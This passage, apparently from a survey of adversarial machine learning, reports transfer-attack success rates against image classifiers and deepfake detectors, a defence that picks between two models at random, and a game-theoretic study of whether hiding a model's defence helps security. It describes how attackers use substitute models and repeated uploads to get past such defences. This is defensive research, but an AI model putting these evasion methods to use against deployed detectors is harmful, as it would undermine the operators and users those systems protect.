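| ResNet-56 | 5.3% | 11.8% | 91% |
| BiT-50x1 | 5.7% | 51.4% | 71% |
| ResNet-50 and ViT hybrid | 51.5% | 58.0% | 45% |
| ViT-B-16 | 88.9% | 45.0% | 33% |
| ViT-B-32 | 75.5% | 62.0% | 31% |

An attack that uses an ordinary ViT-B-32 as the substitute should leave the defence with about 31% accuracy, well below the 57% left by the attack with the specially trained one. The 31% estimate is somewhat low, because each success rate is the best of three attacks and the best attack may differ between the two victims. Part of the remaining gap could be due to a weaker attack on the trained substitute. The defence's answers could hardly have helped the attacker much, since nearly all of them were the true labels. A test with ResNet-56 alone would have made the defence look almost unbreakable.

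The 57% figure also leaves out several kinds of attacker. An attacker with full access to both models can break the defence, as the Self-Attention Gradient Attack showed. An attacker who only guesses the two designs could attack public versions of both at once, and independent copies were good stand-ins for both designs in the CIFAR-10 tests. If the system chooses a model at random again for each upload, an attacker can also resubmit an image that fools only one of them. That image has a 50% chance of getting through on the first attempt and an 87.5% chance of getting through at least once in three attempts.

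### Secrecy about the model

If a defence depends on the attacker not knowing the models, its operator has a reason to keep them secret. Fenaux and colleagues tested a narrower kind of secrecy. In their study, the operator hides only whether the model has a defence against adversarial examples, and not which model it is. They treated the situation as a game in which the operator picks a defended or an ordinary model and the attacker picks a defended or an ordinary substitute. These are the victims' error rates on ImageNet under VNI-FGSM, a close relative of VMI-FGSM:

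| Attacker's substitute | Ordinary victim | Defended victim |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.2% | 30.0% |
| Defended | 34.8% | 36.4% |

An operator who announces which model is in service does best to choose a defended one. The attacker's best response is a defended substitute, which produces an error rate of 36.4%. An operator who keeps the choice secret can mix the two models, using the ordinary one 21.5% of the time. The error rate is then 36.1% with either substitute, so announcing the choice raises the error rate by about a third of a percentage point.

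Fenaux and colleagues repeated the calculation for nine attacks on two datasets. Openness left the operator worse off in 11 of the 18 cases, by at most 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose the attack, the loss was zero on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet. Losses this small are weak evidence of a general conflict between transparency and security, especially as the error rates behind them depend on a handful of substitutes. For instance, VNI-FGSM's error rate on defended CIFAR-10 victims falls from 29.5% to 22.6% when the least robust defended substitute is used instead of the median one.

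The attacker's choice of substitute mattered far more. Against defended CIFAR-10 models, the best attack from an undefended substitute added 4.6 points to the clean error rate, while the best from a defended substitute added 17.2. Attackers can work out that a careful operator probably uses a defence, so secrecy is unlikely to protect a model by leading them to choose the wrong kind of substitute.

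Hiding the exact architecture may help more, since adversarial examples transferred much more easily between the deepfake detectors that shared one. But even when the attacker had neither the victim's architecture nor its full training data, at least one perturbed version fooled the average detector on 64.5% of images. Mamede and colleagues conclude that keeping the model and its training data secret does not make a detector robust.
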